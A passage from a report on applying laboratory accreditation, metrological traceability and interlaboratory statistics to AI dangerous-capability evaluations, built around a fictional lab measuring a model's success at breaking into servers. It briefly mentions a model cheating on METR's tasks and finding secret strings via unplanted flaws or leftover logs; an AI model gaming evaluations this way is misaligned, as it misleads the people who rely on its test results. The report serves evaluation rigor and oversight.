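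STREAM would supply much of the content for reports under clause 7.8. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to give the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs, the uncertainty and the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out. They wrote it for chemical and biological benchmarks but expect it to extend easily to cybersecurity. It covers the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation, so a poor test could still score well. Where publication would be hazardous, they recommend that developers give the details to an independent third party and include its statement in the report. An accredited laboratory could serve as the third party.

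OpenAI's playbook helps a laboratory choose a method by matching the harness to the claim. It recommends the strongest credible setup for finding out what a model can do, a shared setup for comparing models, and a realistic attacker's setup for testing safeguards. It also lists the budget and validity checks that a report should include. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 is relevant to clause 7.1, which requires a laboratory to confirm it has the resources for a job before accepting it. If an evaluation needs 20 business days and the developer offers four, an accredited laboratory should reduce the scope or decline the job.

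The gaps are mostly in how the laboratory is run. Neither the International Network's guidance nor OpenAI's playbook sets competence requirements for staff or provides for recalling faulty reports. AI laboratories could take both from ordinary laboratory practice with little change. Containment is a bigger gap, because the playbook does not address it and the guidance recommends careful isolation but refers readers elsewhere for the configuration. An accreditation body that wanted to assess Fenwick's network would have to write most of the containment requirement itself.

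## What an AI test score can be traced to

Clause 6.5 of ISO/IEC 17025 requires metrological traceability, the documented chain of calibrations that links a result to a stated reference. Fenwick, the fictional laboratory that reported a 42% success rate for a model attacking its servers, would probably find this the hardest clause to meet. Even if its records are perfect, there is no standard unit for a model's ability to break into servers.

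### From a balance to the kilogram

Suppose a laboratory puts a sample on an electronic balance and reads 100.0000 g. The balance turns a force into a number, and the laboratory can't rely on that number until it has checked the balance with a weight of known mass. It sends its 100 g check weight to an accredited calibration laboratory, which compares it with its own reference weights. A national measurement institute has calibrated those reference weights against its standards, which it ties to the definition of the kilogram.

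Until the redefinition that governments approved in 2018, the traceability chain for mass ended at a single object, the international prototype of the kilogram. *Metrological Traceability in Chemical Measurement* (Ellison and Williams, 2019) explains that nobody could compare every mass with that object, so laboratories worked through intermediate standards. The prototype's keepers used it only once every 50 years, according to NIST's *Metrological Traceability* (Possolo, Bruce and Watters, 2021). The definition is now based on a fixed value of the Planck constant, and a laboratory with a Kibble balance, which weighs an object against an electromagnetic force, can realise the unit itself.

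Each comparison adds some doubt. Say the national institute's calibration contributes 0.01 mg, the calibration laboratory's comparison 0.03 mg and the balance itself 0.10 mg. If these errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.01² + 0.03² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.105 mg

The laboratory can therefore report 100.0000 g with a standard uncertainty of about 0.1 mg, nearly all of which comes from its own balance. Another laboratory with its own calibration chain to the kilogram can weigh the sample and check whether the two results agree within their uncertainties.

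A missing uncertainty figure at any step breaks the traceability chain. UKAS (2019), the British accreditation body, held that a calibration certificate must normally state an uncertainty, or the results on it are not traceable. It also rejected the common phrase "the equipment is traceable", because only a result can be traceable, and only if trained staff used a properly maintained and calibrated instrument in a suitable environment.

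JCGM cautions that traceability does not ensure that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose or that nobody made a mistake. Even with a complete traceability chain to the kilogram, a result is useless if the technician weighed the wrong sample.

### A pass rate is a count

Fenwick's 42% comes from counting 84 successes in 200 attempts. Metrologists have argued about counts for some time. The conventional position is that a count is traceable to the number one, which Possolo and colleagues find trivial. In their example, a technician finds 63 neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, among 100 white cells. The count depends on two standards, the whole numbers and a definition of a neutrophil. That definition might be a collection of images that covers the variation among these cells, and the International System of Units (SI) doesn't contain one.

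Fenwick counts successful break-ins, as a medical laboratory counts neutrophils. The model might read the secret file through a flaw that Fenwick never planted, or find the secret string in a log left over from an earlier attempt. Fenwick has to decide whether these count as break-ins, and another laboratory might reasonably decide otherwise. The score also depends on how hard the chosen servers are to break into.

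Some AI results are reported in an SI unit, which can make them seem more traceable than they are. METR's time horizon, for example, is given in hours. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR can trace its timing to the SI second, but the horizon also depends on which tasks and people METR chose. Possolo and colleagues describe the same problem with aspirin. The mass of a tablet's active ingredient may be traceable to the kilogram, but the definition of aspirin is outside the SI.

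### What the standard accepts instead

ISO/IEC 17025 allows for results that cannot be traced to SI units. In such cases, clause 6.5.3, as reproduced in *6.5 Metrological Traceability*, requires the laboratory to show traceability to another appropriate reference. One example is the certified value of a reference material from a competent producer. Another is the results of a reference measurement procedure, specified method or consensus standard that is clearly described, accepted as giving results fit for their intended use, and supported by a suitable comparison.

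ILAC (2020) included the same options in P10, its traceability policy, and made the accreditation body responsible for assessing the evidence of the comparison. IAS repeats the options in its own policy. A note in P10 recommends clearly defining the quantity being measured. The laboratory then needs both proof that it measured that property and no other, and a comparison with the stated reference.

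Chemists already rely on references outside the SI. Some isotope ratio measurements cannot currently be traced to the SI, so in 2015 the international committee in charge of the system decided that laboratories should trace them to particular substances that have agreed values and are recognised as international standards.

Having a specified method that it wrote itself is not enough for Fenwick to meet the clause. Fenwick would also have to show that others accept the method as fit for the purpose, and it has not compared its results with anyone else's. Without these requirements, a laboratory could meet the clause by writing down whatever it happened to do.

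### Quantities that exist only through a method

Many useful measurements are defined by the procedure used to make them. Ellison and Williams give the example of "extractable lead". A laboratory treats a sample with a liquid and measures how much lead comes out. A stronger acid or a longer soak extracts more. Neither figure is wrong, because each measures a different quantity. Ellison and Williams call such quantities operationally defined. Enzyme activity is another, and JCTLM's *Glossary* (2023), from the joint committee for traceability in laboratory medicine, describes the measurement procedure as "an essential element of the definition" of what the laboratory measures.

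Ellison and Williams also give a general form for any result, which helps to show what traceability would require here. A laboratory calculates a result *y* from measured values by a formula that holds only under stated conditions:

*y* = *f*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₘ), given *x*ₘ₊₁, …, *x*ₙ

If validation has shown that the formula and conditions are sufficient, *y* is fully traceable when every *x*, including the conditions, is traceable or has a defined value. For extractable lead, the conditions include the acid's strength and temperature, which the laboratory can trace to the SI. For Fenwick, they include the limit of 100 commands, the harness version and the model's reasoning setting. Some of these, such as the command limit, are easier to control than a temperature because their values are exact. Other conditions, such as the configuration of the computers that serve the model, may be unknown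 to Fenwick.

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) gives a similar list of what an AI benchmark score depends on: the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompting or agent protocol, the computing budget, the judge and the date. Two results from 2026 show how much these factors can affect a score.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its Standard harness. On the same day the same model scored 99.9% with another ARC Prize harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. ARC Prize uses the lower figure for comparisons with other models. The higher figure is also a genuine result, and it is more relevant to someone who wants to know what Astra can do with the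 best available software around it. A report of "99.9% on ARC-AGI-3" is incomplete if it omits the harness, just as a report of lead in soil is incomplete if it omits the acid used to extract the lead.

The other result concerns the scoring rule. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model had cheated. The scoring rule alone made the highest figure about 24 times the lowest, a far wider gap than the one between most competing models. METR did not regard these figures as robust. It had also said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the two larger figures would be doubtful even without the cheating. A second laboratory could examine the choice of scoring rule without running the model, by applying a different rule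 to the stored transcripts. It could not do the same for Astra, because a model takes different actions in a different harness.

Some methods are better than others, even though AI scores are method-defined. A developer could choose a harness that makes its model look weak and still describe that harness in full. The requirement that others accept the method as fit for its intended use protects against this. For dangerous capabilities, that use is usually to find out what a determined attacker could achieve.

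### Three possible references

A frozen open-weight model could serve as the counterpart of a certified reference material. Several laboratories would download the same weights, run them on the same tasks under the same conditions and agree on a score with an uncertainty. If they agreed on 20%, give or take 4 percentage points, and Fenwick got 9%, Fenwick would have good reason to look for a fault in its harness before testing anything else. Fenwick already runs an older model every month to check its system for drift, but an agreed score would let it compare its results with those of other laboratories as well as with its own earlier ones. The model would also run on Fenwick's own computers, so hazardous tasks would not have to leave the building.

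A reference material has to be uniform and stable. Copies of a weights file are identical and don't decay, so they meet this requirement better than a physical material such as soil. The running model is less uniform, because its output can vary with the inference software, numerical precision and hardware. The agreed score would have to come with these settings, or its uncertainty would have to cover the variation they cause.

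One reference model would not be enough. A weak model may fail at the first step of most tasks, and its score would then be little evidence of whether Fenwick can get the best performance from a much stronger one. A panel of frozen models, from weak to strong, could work like the Mohs scale of hardness, which consists of ten minerals from talc to diamond. Geologists place a specimen on that scale by finding out which minerals it scratches and which scratch it. With a panel, Fenwick could at least say that a new model performs between two known ones, though the top of the panel would be hard to fill because the strongest models are mostly closed.

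Little groundwork exists for such a panel. Costa collected public records on 62 AI systems up to August 2026, and none of the 35 open-weight systems among them has a METR time horizon. His sample does not cover every system, but it suggests that open-weight models, which any laboratory could use as references, are missing from one of the most widely cited series of results.

A fixed harness would serve as a reference procedure, as ARC Prize's Standard harness already does for one benchmark. However, a harness that suits one year's models may limit the performance of the next year's. A laboratory could publish two scores, one from the fixed harness for comparison and one from its best elicitation for judging danger, as long as readers could tell them apart.

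The last candidate is a task set with verified answers. It is the closest equivalent to the collection of neutrophil images because it defines what counts as a success. A laboratory could use it to check its grader as well as to test models. Proficiency-testing organisers often have surplus samples, and ILAC advises laboratories to check that these are still stable before relying on them. For tasks left over from an exercise between laboratories, the equivalent check is whether they have leaked into training data.

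### How reference task sets fail

SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, was for some time a common measure of coding ability. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the set and said it no longer served as one. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

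The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the 59.4% cannot be applied to the rest. It still means that roughly 82 of the 500 problems, about a sixth, could mark a correct answer wrong. Such faults matter most for the best models, because once a model has solved nearly everything solvable, its remaining failures are largely on the faulty problems. Memorised answers push scores up, so there are errors in both directions. Their sizes are unknown, so no one can correct an old score by adding a few points. Other task sets also need checking, and in 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro as well.

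Epoch AI, a research organisation, found errors in its own reference, the FrontierMath benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. A revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. When that tier launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on it. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version. Most of that rise must be real progress, because even if 42% of the original tier was faulty and the early model deserved credit for every faulty problem, it would have scored only 47%. Smaller differences between old and new scores are much less reliable.

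Costa tried to derive a formula for converting scores from version 1.0 of METR's time-horizon tests to version 1.1, using seven models that METR had measured on both. On a logarithmic scale, the fitted line had a slope of 1.206, so a model with twice another's horizon on the old version had about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one. Multiplying every old figure by the same factor, which is a simple shift on the logarithmic scale, would therefore not work. Seven models are too few for a precise estimate, and the slope's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.021 to 1.390. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a simple shift would take about 31 models measured on both versions. He recommends that evaluators choose such a panel in advance, across a range of scores and model families.

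Physical references fail too, and their producers have procedures for handling this. NIST puts expiry dates on its certificates for reference materials and sometimes corrects the values. In 2019 it reissued a 1999 certificate for a cast iron after re-evaluating the uncertainties. It asks buyers to register so that it can notify them of changes. A publisher of AI task sets could adopt these practices cheaply. If six tasks turned out to have wrong answers, the publisher would notify Fenwick, which could then check which of its past reports relied on them.

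Someone would also have to confirm that the benchmark's publisher is competent. Where no accredited producer of a reference material exists, IAS accepts others only if they meet ISO 17034, the standard for such producers, and the material suits its intended use. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI benchmarks are far from meeting such requirements. It reviewed about 100 studies of benchmark shortcomings and called benchmarks a "far from standardised" set of techniques. Inadequate documentation was among the recurring complaints.

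### Which model did the laboratory test?

An AI laboratory has to establish which model it tested, just as a chemist has to confirm what a substance is as well as how much of it there is. A product name may point to whichever version is newest, which is one reason Fenwick needs the developer's internal identifier. But the developer also controls that identifier, and a laboratory cannot see from outside whether the developer has changed the model it refers to.

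A cryptographic hash of the weights would be much stronger. It is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. The developer could give Fenwick the hash of the tested version without revealing the weights. If a regulator later had access to the released model's weights, it could calculate their hash and check whether the two hashes matched.

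Only someone with the weights can calculate the hash, so Fenwick would depend on the developer's honesty unless secure hardware supplied independent proof. The hash also covers only the weights. The same file can behave very differently with the safeguards off or with another system prompt (the standing instruction that the developer places before the user's). A laboratory therefore needs a record of the whole configuration: the weights, the numerical precision, the system prompt, the tools, and the filters on requests and answers. If a developer compresses the weights slightly to save memory, the hash changes completely, though the model may behave almost as before, so a mismatch doesn't show whether the difference matters.

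Researchers have tried to detect model substitution from a model's answers alone. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared text from commercial services with text from the original weights of Meta's Llama models, and found that 11 of 31 services produced measurably different output. Individual answers don't need to match, because the method tests whether the two samples come from the same probability distribution. But in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai and colleagues found that tests based on text alone are unreliable at detecting subtle changes, such as compressed weights, and providers that switch models only some of the time.

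These tests need a reference, and Fenwick has no original weights to use as one for an unreleased model. But it can create a reference for later. It could collect 50 answers to each of the 20 short prompts that it sends to check for changes during the job, and store them with the report. After the launch, a second laboratory could collect the same number of answers from the public version and test for a difference. If it found one, it could not tell from the comparison which change was responsible, and the developer may well have added safeguards in the meantime. Readers would still know that the score might not apply to the public version.

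### From the score back to the transcript

Clause 7.5 already calls for technical records from which others could repeat a test. For an evidence trail those records also need to connect, so that a reader with access can start from a published number and reach the model's actual behaviour without asking the staff. For Fenwick's 42%, the minimum would be:

1. the published score, with the scoring rule and the program version that calculated it;
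2. a table with one row for each of the 200 attempts, plus a row and a reason for every attempt that Fenwick excluded or restarted;
3. for each row, the grader's version and decision, and any human correction;
4. the complete transcript behind each decision, with a hash that would expose later editing;
5. for each transcript, the task version, harness version, settings, budget, date and full identity of the model;
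6. the reference results that applied at the time, such as the frozen model's latest score and any known errors in the tasks.

An assessor can test this by choosing one attempt at random and tracing it back from the score. The assessor should then check in the other direction, from the provider's usage records to Fenwick's table, because tracing back from the score can't reveal attempts that are missing from the table. If the records show 215 sessions with the model and the table accounts for only 200, Fenwick has to explain the other 15.

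JCGM advises laboratories to put effort into tracing each input in proportion to how much it contributes to the result. For calibrations that laboratories do themselves, UKAS relaxed its requirements where the calibration changed the stated uncertainty by no more than 5%. Fenwick could reasonably spend more effort on documenting its command limit and its treatment of cheating than on documenting the exact second each attempt began.

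According to Possolo and colleagues, whoever provides a result must support the claim that it is traceable, and the user must assess whether that claim is valid. This division of responsibility is harder to apply to AI tests. A customer who buys a calibrated weight can read the certificate, but the public cannot read Fenwick's transcripts, which belong to a confidential job and may contain working attacks. An assessor or regulator would have to check the records on the public's behalf.

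### A borrowed word

One could object that this has little to do with metrological traceability. A balance is linked to the kilogram by a chain of calibrations, each with a numerical uncertainty that passes to the next. An evidence trail consists of files, which can show that Fenwick obtained 84 successes but do not correct its score against a better measurement. On this view, calling the score "traceable" makes good record-keeping sound as authoritative as calibration. Eriksson and colleagues recall that a bench mark was originally a groove that surveyors used as a fixed point for measuring heights, but publishers of AI benchmarks keep changing them.

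The objection is right about most current scores, but it is weaker as a claim about what is possible, because metrologists have accepted references other than units. *What metrological traceability is and what it is not* (Theodorsson, 2022) lists the certified value of a reference material as a possible reference, alongside the definition of an SI unit. Possolo and colleagues accept that a classification, such as the identity of a mineral or a stretch of DNA, can be traceable to a reference that the relevant community recognises. The same could apply to a "pass" or "fail" on an AI test, which is also a classification.

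The theory of uncertainty for classifications is still being developed. In *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, point out that neither the international vocabulary of metrology nor the main guide to measurement uncertainty covers it. The draft of the vocabulary's next edition (JCGM, 2023) includes a chapter on nominal properties, such as class labels. Bilson and colleagues propose giving each possible class a probability and using those probabilities in later calculations. They also extend the term "traceability chain" to data that pass through several processing steps.

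An AI grader could give the probability that an answer deserves a pass. For ten borderline answers at 60% each, the expected number of passes is six, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 if the errors are independent. The laboratory can then include in the score the uncertainty that plain pass or fail grades would hide. To calibrate the grader, in something close to the original sense of the word, the laboratory would need to check against human judgements that about 60% of such answers deserve a pass.

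So the weaker form of traceability seems worth having, but only if the report names the reference. Saying only that "Fenwick's results are traceable" would be an overstatement. Fenwick could write instead that the model scored 42% on version 3 of its server set, with version 2 of its harness and a limit of 100 commands. It could add that a named reference model scored 19% in the same month, against an agreed value of 20%. Fenwick could report the first result today, but the comparison would require several laboratories to run the same reference model and find out how closely their scores agree.

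## The statistics of agreement between laboratories

Before Fenwick can judge its score on a reference model against an agreed value, it needs to know how much competent laboratories' scores normally differ. Statisticians estimate this by splitting the variation in results into variation within each laboratory and variation between laboratories. The usual method comes from ISO 5725, a series of standards on the accuracy of measurement methods.

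### Laboratory effects and run errors

When several laboratories apply one method to the same object, each result in the ISO 5725 model is a sum of three terms:

*y* = *m* + *B* + *e*

Here *y* is a single result, such as the pass rate from one run through a task set. The general mean, *m*, is the average the method would give across all the laboratories using it. The laboratory effect, *B*, is how far one laboratory's results tend to fall above or below *m*. It stays the same while that laboratory repeats the test under the same conditions. The run error, *e*, changes from run to run. Standards Malaysia's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2002), which is identical to ISO's 1994 text, lists climate, equipment tolerances and operators' training among the causes of *B*. In an AI laboratory, the causes would include the harness, the instructions to the model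 and the grader.

The variance of a quantity is the square of its standard deviation. If σ_r² is the variance of *e* (repeatability) and σ_L² is the variance of *B* (between laboratories), the reproducibility variance σ_R² is their sum:

σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r²

Its square root, σ_R, is the standard deviation to expect among single results from different laboratories.

The laboratories must all test the same object, but it can stay in one place. Standards Malaysia gives the example of an oil storage tank, to which each laboratory sends its own operators and equipment. Evaluators do much the same when they bring their own harnesses to a model on the developer's computers.

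### Four laboratories, one model

Suppose Fenwick and three other fictional laboratories, Marlow, Calder and Dunmore, test one model on the same 100 servers. Each laboratory makes five runs, and the model attempts every server once per run. Within each laboratory, the pass rate varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The figures in this example are invented, but researchers have measured variation between runs in real evaluations.

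| Laboratory | Average of five runs | Difference from the overall mean |
|---|---|---|
| Fenwick | 42% | −8 |
| Marlow | 47% | −3 |
| Calder | 51% | +1 |
| Dunmore | 60% | +10 |

The overall mean is 50%. The squares of the differences add up to 174, and dividing by 3 (one fewer than the number of laboratories) gives a variance of 58. A little of this is run error, because an average of five runs still has a variance of 3²/5 = 1.8. Subtracting it leaves the variance between laboratories:

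σ_L² = 58 − 1.8 = 56.2, so σ_L ≈ 7.5 points

σ_R² = 56.2 + 3² = 65.2, so σ_R ≈ 8.1 points

About 86% of the reproducibility variance therefore comes from differences between laboratories.

These standard deviations give limits for the difference between two results. The difference has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single result, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. The multiplier is therefore 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8. Two runs in the same laboratory should differ by no more than about 8 points (2.8 × 3) in 95% of cases. For single runs in two different laboratories, the limit is about 23 points (2.8 × 8.1).

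Fenwick and Dunmore are 18 points apart, which is within the limit, but this is weak reassurance because their own results helped to set that limit. Normally, laboratories establish the limits in one experiment and apply them to later results. Standards Malaysia notes that pronounced differences between laboratory averages may mean that the written method isn't detailed enough. If the method let each laboratory choose its own instructions, that would be the first thing to examine.

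### What this does to a 50% threshold

Suppose the developer has promised to delay the release if the model's success rate reaches 50%. If Fenwick considers only its own repeatability, its average has a standard error of 3/√5, or 1.3 points, and it reports a 95% range of about 39% to 45%, so the developer can go ahead. Dunmore uses the same method and reports 57% to 63%, which means the developer must wait. Both calculations are correct, but each range accounts only for the variation among one laboratory's own repeated results.

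When Fenwick's average is used to estimate what laboratories in general would find, its standard deviation is √(56.2 + 1.8), or 7.6 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 27% to 57%. The equivalent ranges for the other three laboratories also include 50%, so none of the four could settle the question alone. A single laboratory's average would have to be below about 35% or above about 65% to settle it.

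If Fenwick made 50 runs instead of five, the standard deviation would fall only from 7.6 to 7.5 points, whereas averaging the results of all four laboratories halves it to 3.8. A regulator with a fixed budget should therefore usually pay for a second laboratory before paying for more runs in the first.

The choice of laboratory can also determine the outcome. If the general mean were 55%, about a quarter of laboratories like these would still report an average below 50%. A developer that could choose its evaluator would have an incentive to hire one of them.

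### When each laboratory draws its own tasks

To limit leakage, an organiser might have each laboratory draw its own 100 tasks from a large secret pool. One laboratory may then get easier tasks than another, which adds further variance to the scores. This added variance is largest when the model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest. At a pass rate of 50%, drawing a task is then like tossing a coin, and the standard deviation of a laboratory's score is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points.

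In the example it is smaller. At a pass rate of 50%, the run error and the draw together have a variance of 25. The run error accounts for 9, which leaves 16 for the draw, a standard deviation of 4 points. Separate draws raise the reproducibility standard deviation from 8.1 to 9.0 points and the limit for two laboratories from 23 to 25. The increase would be larger among laboratories that agreed well. If σ_L were only 2 points, separate draws would raise σ_R from 3.6 to 5.4.

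Repeated runs do not reduce the extra 4 points, because each laboratory keeps the same tasks. Drawing 400 tasks instead of 100 would halve the extra to 2 points. The organiser could also sort the task pool by difficulty and give every laboratory the same mix of easy and hard tasks.

### Pass or fail

An attempt on a server ends in a pass or a fail, but ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) covers only results on a continuous scale. A result may be calculated from many observations, so a pass rate over 100 tasks can reasonably qualify. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the part of the series on estimating precision also assumes that results are approximately normally distributed. This assumption works well enough for pass rates around 50% but badly when successes are rare. If laboratories averaged 4% on a set of weapons tasks,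 with a standard deviation of 8 points, a normal distribution would put about three in ten results below zero.

Takeshita and Suzuki (2020), in *Precision for binary measurement methods and results under beta-binomial distributions*, propose a model that avoids this. Each laboratory has its own probability of a pass, which follows a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, *a* and *b*. Each attempt in that laboratory is then a toss of a weighted coin. For a single attempt, the three variances are:

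σ_r² = *ab* / [(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b* + 1)]

σ_L² = *ab* / [(*a* + *b*)²(*a* + *b* + 1)]

σ_R² = *ab* / (*a* + *b*)²

The average pass rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The within-laboratory variance divided by the between-laboratory variance equals *a* + *b*, so a large sum means that the laboratories nearly agree. Takeshita and Suzuki's formula for estimating *a* and *b* from data inverts this ratio, so anyone who applies the model should work from the definitions.

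In the example, an average of 0.5 and a σ_L of 0.075 give *a* and *b* values of about 22 each. For a run of 100 attempts, the variance is σ_L² + σ_r²/100, and the standard deviation is 9.0 points. The figure is the same when each laboratory draws its own tasks, because the model treats all attempts as interchangeable. The model therefore overstates the run error when the task set is fixed, and an analyst would need to add a term for each task's difficulty.

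The model can't make up for a lack of data. Takeshita and Suzuki apply it to a laboratory test for chemicals that cause skin allergies, in which five laboratories each tested hydroquinone three times. Four laboratories got a positive result every time, and the fifth got only one. They found no statistically significant difference between the laboratories. Simple counting leads to the same conclusion, because two misses placed at random among 15 tests would fall in the same laboratory one time in seven. An AI evaluation with a few long tasks and three attempts at each would have the same problem.

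### Scoring a laboratory

ISO 5725 describes the precision of a method. To judge a laboratory, organisers of proficiency tests use a different standard, ISO 13528, which includes several scores. One is the z score, as defined by ISO (2015) in an edition that it has since replaced:

z = (*x* − *x*_ref) / σ_pt

Here *x* is the laboratory's result, *x*_ref is the organiser's assigned value for the object, and σ_pt is the standard deviation that the organiser would accept among competent laboratories. By convention, a laboratory should investigate a score beyond 2 in either direction and take corrective action if the score is beyond 3. Suppose the assigned value is an expert laboratory's score of 55% for the model, and the organiser sets σ_pt at 5 percentage points. Fenwick's z score is (42 − 55)/5 = −2.6, so Fenwick should look for a cause.

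The E_n score also takes account of the uncertainty that each side claims:

E_n = (laboratory value − reference value) / √(U_lab² + U_ref²)

U_lab and U_ref are expanded uncertainties, usually twice the standard uncertainty, so that each range covers about 95% of reasonable values. A laboratory passes if its score lies between −1 and 1. If Fenwick reports 42 ± 10 and the reference value is 55 ± 6, then:

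E_n = (42 − 55) / √(10² + 6²) = −13/11.7 ≈ −1.1

Fenwick narrowly fails because its result was too low, its claimed uncertainty was too small, or both. If it had claimed ± 12, the same 42% would have passed with a score of −0.97. A laboratory can therefore pass by claiming a larger uncertainty, so the organiser should also check that the claimed uncertainty is small enough for the decision. The z score doesn't have this weakness, because the organiser sets σ_pt.

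### Too few laboratories

In a large scheme, an organiser can use the participants' own average as the assigned value and their own spread as σ_pt. This fails in a small group, because one bad result inflates the spread used to judge it. With *n* laboratories, the largest possible z score under this method is (*n* − 1)/√*n*. That is 1.5 for four laboratories and about 2.3 for seven, so even a nonsensical result could not reach 3, the level that calls for corrective action. A score of 3 is possible only with at least 11 laboratories.

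European Accreditation's *Guidelines for the assessment of the appropriateness of small interlaboratory comparisons* (2026) gives accreditation bodies advice on comparisons with at most seven participants. It repeats ISO's recommendation against scoring participants using the mean and standard deviation of their own results. It distinguishes three scenarios. In the first and best, the organiser has a traceable reference value that is independent of the participants. In the second, other evidence supports an assigned value, such as an earlier comparison on the same object. In the third, there is no reliable assigned value, and any scores are for information only.

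A new closed model would usually fall into the last scenario. A frozen open-weight model that laboratories had already tested together might qualify for the middle one, which is another reason to use reference models. European Accreditation also wants organisers to keep the assigned value confidential. That would be hard with a public model, because a participant could look up published scores and adjust its harness to match them.

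The estimate of reproducibility is also poor when few laboratories take part. Standards Malaysia warns that the 95% limits may be considerably wrong with fewer than 30 laboratories, and gives a formula for planning an experiment. By that formula, with four laboratories, five runs each and variances like those in the example, the estimate of σ_R could be up to about 71% too high or too low. With 15 laboratories, the estimate could be off by about a third. The four laboratory averages in the example have a standard deviation of 7.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 4 to 28 points.

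Organisers commonly recruit between eight and 15 laboratories, according to Standards Malaysia. The International Network, which has run joint tests, has ten members, so eight of them would have to take part to reach even the low end of that range. Ideally, the organiser would also choose participants at random from all laboratories that use the method, rather than relying only on reference laboratories or those that helped to develop it, but in AI evaluation there may be very few others.

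### Skill, method and shared mistakes

ISO 5725 does not require an independent true value. Standards Malaysia accepts that in many technical situations the method alone defines the level of the test, so *B* measures a laboratory's distance from its peers, not from the true value. This is useful for most products, because a laboratory effect is a nuisance to be removed, but in an AI comparison the effect may reflect the laboratory's skill. If Dunmore scored 10 points above the mean because its harness helped the model recover from errors, the average of the four laboratories describes their abilities as well as the model's.

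Laboratories in other fields can also disagree widely when each chooses its own method. Bonfiglio, Pompoli and colleagues (2018), in *How reproducible are methods to measure the dynamic viscoelastic properties*, compared 14 sets of measurements on five porous materials, such as foam and glass wool. Each laboratory used its routine method for measuring elasticity. Some squeezed the sample, while others twisted it or sent waves through it, and reproducibility was poor. Nobody had checked beforehand that the samples were uniform, so differences between samples may have caused some of the disagreement. AI laboratories that test identical model weights can largely rule out that explanation, but they have at least as much freedom to choose their methods.

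A laboratory can also agree with its peers on one measurement and not on another. *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (Takeshita, Ikeuchi and Suzuki, 2026) analysed tests by five laboratories on lung fluid from rats exposed to nanomaterials. The variance between laboratories was about 11 times the repeatability variance for one enzyme, but less than a third of it for total protein. An accreditation body should therefore be wary of treating good agreement on cyber tasks as evidence that laboratories will agree on chemistry tasks.

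Their model could be useful for AI evaluations because it gives each laboratory its own baseline and response to the dose. An evaluator could replace the dose with the computing budget and see whether Fenwick starts lower than Dunmore or gains less from each increase. The model assumes a straight-line relationship and that every laboratory uses the same budgets.

Shared tools cause the opposite problem, in which laboratories agree because they all make the same error. If all four laboratories used a harness that cut off the servers' output too early, every score would be too low and the comparison would not show it. ISO 5725 calls this a bias of the method, and it is part of *m*. The standard example is a sulfur test that consistently fails to extract all the sulfur. Standards Malaysia explains that laboratories can ignore such a bias when they compare results from the same method, but that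 anyone comparing a result with a limit that refers to the true value must account for it. A release threshold is meant to refer to the true value.

Even partly shared errors reduce the value of extra laboratories. If ρ is the correlation between the laboratories' errors, *n* laboratories provide as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four laboratories are equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones. An organiser could reduce the correlation by requiring at least one participant to write its own harness and grader.

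### Average or best result?

The four laboratories average 50%, and the highest result is 60%. If the exercise tests whether laboratories can follow the same fixed method, the right standard is the average or an independent reference. A laboratory that scores 10 points above the average has then probably departed from the method or made a mistake.

The average is a poor standard when the aim is an upper bound on a dangerous capability. If Dunmore's transcripts show genuine break-ins, Fenwick's failures do not cancel them, because an attacker needs only one approach that works. With an assigned value of 50% and a σ_pt of 5 points, Dunmore would have a z score of 2, at the threshold for an investigation, while Calder's 51% would look almost perfect. Such a scheme would give laboratories an incentive to elicit the capability no better than their peers do.

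But the highest result may be too high because of luck or mistakes. Luck has a fairly small effect if each laboratory averages several runs. Among four equally good laboratories with the run error in the example, the highest five-run average would be about 1.4 points too high, while the best of all 20 runs would be about 5.6 points too high. Mistakes such as a leaked solution, a lenient grader or a higher command limit can matter more. Each would raise the score, so choosing the maximum favours laboratories that made such mistakes. The maximum also tends to rise as more laboratories join, which makes it hard to compare one exercise with the next.

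For an upper bound, the reference should probably be the highest result that passes review. Reviewers would check Dunmore's successful transcripts for shortcuts and confirm that Dunmore used the same limits and scoring rule as the others. Another laboratory would then rerun Dunmore's harness, and the organiser would use the new score, because luck may have inflated the original one. If Fenwick got 58% with Dunmore's harness, elicitation caused most of the gap between their original scores.

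Once the organiser has set 58% as the reference, it should count only lower scores as poor performance. If a laboratory later reached 65% with clean transcripts, that score would be a better reference. Even the best verified score is only a lower bound, but 58% settles the developer's decision because it is above the 50% threshold.

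## Experiments that repeat the same AI evaluation

The example with four laboratories assumed that a pass rate varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Several teams have measured this variation in real evaluations by running the same test repeatedly. Their results range from under 1 point to about 6, so 3 points is realistic.

### How far one score moves

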